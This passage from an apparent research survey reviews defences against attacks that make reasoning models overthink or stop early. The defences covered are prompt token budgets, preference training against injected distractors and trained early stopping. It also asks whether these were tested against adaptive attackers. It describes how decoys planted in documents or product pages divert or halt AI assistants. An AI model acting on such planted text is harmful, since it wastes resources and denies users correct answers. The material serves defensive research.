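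Instructions to reason briefly have the same weakness. Gu and colleagues cite a method that asks the model to be concise, which shortened responses by about 48% with almost no loss of accuracy outside mathematics. Another method, TALE, estimates the difficulty of each request and writes a token budget into the prompt. Neither method enforces a limit, and if TALE's estimate takes the outside text into account, a decoy could inflate the budget.

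The question alone can also fail to show how much reasoning an honest request needs. A request to find the errors in an attached contract looks the same whether the contract has one page or 100, so a system that ignored the contract might set the effort too low. The method also does not protect against a user who is the attacker, because the question is then the untrusted text.

### Training models to stop or stay on task

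Training can change how a model responds to a distraction, instead of limiting the model from outside. *Distractor Injection Attacks on Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares three kinds of training as defences against diversion, using prompts that contain both a main task and an irrelevant one. The first trains the model to imitate correct responses, the second trains it to prefer a correct response over a distracted one, and the third applies both in sequence.

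The preference training minimises

loss = −log σ( β · [ log (π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)) − log (π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)) ] )

where x is the prompt with the distraction, y⁺ the correct response and y⁻ the distracted one. π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before this training, β sets the strength of the preference, and σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the correct response becomes more likely relative to the distracted one than it was before training. Imitation alone never shows the model the response it should avoid.

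A model trained this way might also ignore secondary tasks that an honest user wants done. For example, a user may ask an assistant to deal with an email that contains several questions, and the model could mistake those questions for distractions. Tests of this training would need to include such requests as well as unfamiliar distractions.

*Settle* trains a model to end its trace once further reasoning is unlikely to help. With a cap of about 16,000 tokens, the training cut Qwen3-4B's average token count from 4,829 to 2,904 and lowered its accuracy by half a percentage point. Another trained version averaged 2,356 tokens and scored 93.7%, compared with 80.8% for the untrained model when a cap held it to a similar average. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* reports a similar advantage for trained models, whose accuracy stayed within 1.4 percentage points of the original's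 at about 2,000 tokens.

For honest users, then, training reduces accuracy much less than a cap does. It is less clear how well training protects against an attack. A model trained to stop when it has the answer may well keep working on a decoy, because it hasn't answered the user's question yet. Training that makes stopping more likely in general could also make a shortening attack easier.

Missing-premise problems need different training, because they have no answer at which a model could stop. Wang and colleagues, who automated attacks that use such problems, suggest training models on problems with incomplete or contradictory premises to teach them to decline or ask for clarification, but did not test this. Such training might also help with contradictory passages in retrieved documents.

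### Which defences faced an adaptive attack

Zhang and colleagues note in their survey of resource consumption that most methods for reducing excessive reasoning come from research on efficiency, and few take attackers into account. Gu and colleagues consider it unproven that budget-based methods can withstand adaptive attacks.

The 2026 tests that included attacks mostly used ones designed without the defence in mind. OverThink's tailored decoy comes closest to an adaptive attack. Kumar and colleagues tied it to important facts in the document so that a filter would either leave it in or remove something the model needed. Accuracy halved after filtering, which is consistent with that plan. However, they did not optimise the decoy against the filter or paraphraser used in the test.

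ReasoningBomb's training kept its prompts close to natural language, which helps them evade detectors in general, but the attacker received no feedback from the detectors that Liu and colleagues later used. In its abstract, *Beyond Content Safety* claims robust resilience against adaptive evasion. However, its live tests used existing attacks, and the researchers write in the discussion that robustness against adaptive attackers needs further investigation. The attack success rates measured with the monitor on may therefore be too low, as they were in early tests of image purifiers.

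An adaptive test would let the attacker revise its input after each alarm, and would measure how many tokens the model used and how many correct answers users still received. It would also have to include attackers who want to set off the alarm. For example, someone who plants text on a rival's product page may be satisfied if every shopping assistant that reads it stops without giving an answer.
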